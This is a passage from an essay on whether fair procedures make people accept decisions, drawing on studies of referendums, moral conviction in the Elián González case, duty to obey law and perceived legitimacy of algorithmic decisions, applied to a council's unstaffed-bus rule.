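The referendum did make the process seem fairer, by 0.12, but getting the preferred decision made it seem fairer by 0.26, so people were judging the procedure partly by its result. This helps explain why survey respondents who think a procedure is fair so often accept its outcome, since someone who likes the outcome will tend to report both. If a council relied on such a survey and scheduled more hearings to win over its opponents, it would probably persuade fewer of them than it hoped.

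However, most of these experiments compared one respectable procedure with another. The procedure came closest to mattering as much as the outcome in an experiment with 210 pupils, when the experimenters sided with the option that had lost a class's vote and made everybody vote again. Letting the first vote stand raised acceptance by 0.14, while getting the preferred decision raised it by 0.25. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that a council with decent hearings could gain little acceptance by improving them and still lose a good deal by rigging them.

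The experiments also measured reactions to a single decision, soon after people heard about it. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many years. Tyler found in *Governing Amid Diversity* that how fairly people think a national political institution makes decisions influences how legitimate they think it is. The engineer might stay just as angry about the buses but still think the council worth talking to next year.

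### Elián González

The psychologist Linda Skitka argues that procedures matter much less to people who hold a view with moral conviction, meaning that they experience it as part of their basic beliefs about right and wrong. She and Elizabeth Mullen tested this in 2002 on a custody dispute that had divided the United States.

Rescuers found five-year-old Elián González drifting off Florida in 1999, after his mother had drowned on the way from Cuba. His relatives in Miami wanted to keep him, but his father wanted him back. MPR News' *How the battle over Elian Gonzalez helped change U.S. Cuba policy* (2015) recounts how federal agents seized the boy from the relatives' home over the Easter weekend of 2000. According to ADST, an American diplomatic history association, he returned to Cuba that June, after the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that he was too young to apply for asylum.

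*Moral Spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008) describes Skitka and Mullen's survey of a national random sample of Americans about the Elián González case. The strength of people's moral convictions about the case predicted their judgments of the outcome's fairness better than their views of the procedure did. Someone who was sure that the boy belonged with his father was likely to think the result fair, whatever she thought of the courts.

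A survey like this can't show how people would have reacted to a different procedure, because everyone was reacting to the same raid and court rulings. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments that vary the procedure. In one, some participants had a say in how a group divided a donation to a charity, and others did not. The charity's aims either agreed or conflicted with the participant's position on abortion. Having a say made the process seem fairer. But among people with strong moral convictions about abortion, only the charity's aims affected whether the decision itself seemed fair.

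Another experiment described a criminal defendant who was either killed by vigilantes before his trial or executed after a fair one. Participants convinced of his guilt thought his death equally fair in both cases, and those convinced of his innocence thought it equally unfair. The trial made a difference only to participants who were unsure whether he was guilty.

Skitka and colleagues also offer an explanation. Across 21 political issues, people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to regard their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as true everywhere (0.44). Someone who thinks her position is a fact will not expect a vote to change it. The dispatcher therefore thinks the eleven people were wrong about unstaffed buses, despite the hearings.

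### Does conviction really override procedure?

Napier and Tyler (2008), in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?*, re-examined Skitka's claim. In reply, Skitka and Mullen (2008) maintained that what people thought of a procedure before a decision had "surprisingly little or no effect" on their later judgements. They conceded that these earlier views sometimes predicted later views of the procedure, even when people had a moral stake in the outcome.

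The timing matters because, as the Swedish experiments showed, people revise their opinion of a procedure once they know the result. If researchers ask about fairness only afterwards, they may mistake disappointment for a belief that the procedure was unfair. Asking beforehand avoids this but misses anything that happens later, which in the González case included armed agents entering a family's house. The title of Skitka and Mullen's reply says that moral convictions "often" override concerns about procedure, which is more defensible than saying they always do.

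Whether Skitka's questions measure moral conviction is also debatable. Researchers typically ask people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far their feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions". Someone who only has a strong preference might choose 5 because a moral conviction sounds more respectable. Skitka and colleagues reply that people, including small children, can distinguish moral questions from matters of taste or custom, and that many of their results hold after they control for how important people say an attitude is to them and how certain they say they are of it.

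This is a reasonable defence, but strong feeling may still explain part of the pattern. A study in Switzerland and the United States, which Esaiasson and colleagues discuss, found that procedures made no difference to people who considered the issue important. Skitka and colleagues reject importance as a stand-in for moral conviction. The distinction may not matter much to the council, because the passenger will resist the rule whether she is defending a principle or just badly needs to get home.

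A conviction of this kind is also no evidence that the person is right. Participants who were certain that the defendant was guilty were content with a lynching.

### A duty to obey laws one already agrees with

The council's opponents might comply out of a general sense that people should follow the rules. Noam Gur and Jonathan Jackson examined this sense of duty in a chapter of the collection that Meyerson and colleagues edited. They used a 2012 survey of 1,603 Americans, who said how often in the past five years they had shoplifted, dumped rubbish illegally, made a false insurance claim or bought goods that might be stolen. Eighty-two per cent said they had done none of these things. Respondents also said how wrong these acts were and whether people should do what the law says.

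A sense of duty to obey the law made little difference to how often people broke it among those who thought the acts least wrong, but a large difference among those who thought them most wrong. For someone in this last group, Gur and Jackson's model predicts about 0.5 offences in five years if their sense of duty was one standard deviation below average, and just under 0.2 if it was average. People also felt more of a duty to obey the law if they believed that the police acted lawfully, so official conduct may affect compliance indirectly.

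This is discouraging for the council, which needs the sense of duty to influence people who disagree with it. If the same pattern held for the buses, the hearings would increase compliance most among residents who already approved of the rule. But the survey relies on people admitting to offences, and it can't establish cause and effect. It also concerns people who see little harm in breaking a law, whereas the dispatcher thinks complying would be wrong, and a sense of duty may affect him quite differently.

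### When software makes the decision

In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman asked people to rate short descriptions of companies using algorithms, and varied the outcome, the data and the safeguards. Notices and impact assessments generally did not make a decision seem more legitimate, but a good outcome did. When the outcome was bad, offering an appeal made the decision seem more legitimate, but most of this benefit disappeared if the company had used arbitrary or morally dubious data, such as the day of the week or race.

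Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, studied the reasons that authorities give. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education, and showed them three cases: an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother applying for a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. Some participants read that a person had made the decision, and others read that it was automated. Some got no reasons, some got only a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations, some saw the general rule, and some saw the rule applied to the individual's circumstances.

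On average, people thought automated decisions were less fair than human ones. Both kinds seemed fairer when they came with reasons specific to the case than when they came with general rules or no reasons. Specific reasons helped automated decisions more, which narrowed the gap and in some cases effectively closed it. Earlier experiments that Henning and Langenbach cite found that hearings and human oversight also made automated decisions seem fairer.

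So an agency that automates its decisions can reasonably expect fewer complaints if it explains each decision properly. But participants were judging whether a stranger's case seemed fair, and someone who has lost her own daycare place may be harder to satisfy. Participants also could not check whether the reasons were accurate. The Swedish employment service's unreliable explanation could reassure a jobseeker without helping her challenge the decision.

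Both of these studies, like most experiments on AI and fairness, concern decisions that a system makes about particular people, not the decision to deploy the system. The Swedish experiments on begging and religious symbols didn't involve AI, but they may be a better guide to whether people will accept a deployment decision, because they concerned a public body making a rule for everyone. If so, a city that holds a referendum on police facial recognition should not expect the losing side to accept the result just because there was a vote.

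### What the council can expect

A better procedure is most likely to calm people whose complaint is about the procedure. Someone who believed the rumour about bribes might drop her objection if the council published its dealings with the manufacturer, because she had nothing against the buses. Someone the council refused a place on its door-to-door van might be satisfied by a letter explaining how the rule applied to her.

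The students who wanted cheaper fares will probably put up with longer hours, because their preference was mild and they had other things to think about. The Swedish results suggest that the hearings will have little effect on this.

The engineer could change her mind if the procedure produced new evidence. If the council let her help design a wet-road trial and the buses passed, she would have a reason to lower her estimate of the risk, which another chance to speak would not give her. None of these experiments tested the effect of producing new evidence, though it may be the most useful thing a procedure can do in a dispute about safety.

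Further hearings are unlikely to satisfy the dispatcher, who has a moral conviction about the result, or the passenger, who suffers its effects every night. The council would probably do better to spend the money on moving him to the day shift and putting an attendant on her bus. It would still owe them both a hearing, because people are entitled to one whether or not it makes them easier to govern.

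Companies should expect much the same from their staff. If Google had carefully consulted the employees who opposed Project Maven and then renewed the contract, some might have been less angry about how it treated them, but most would probably still have thought the work was wrong.
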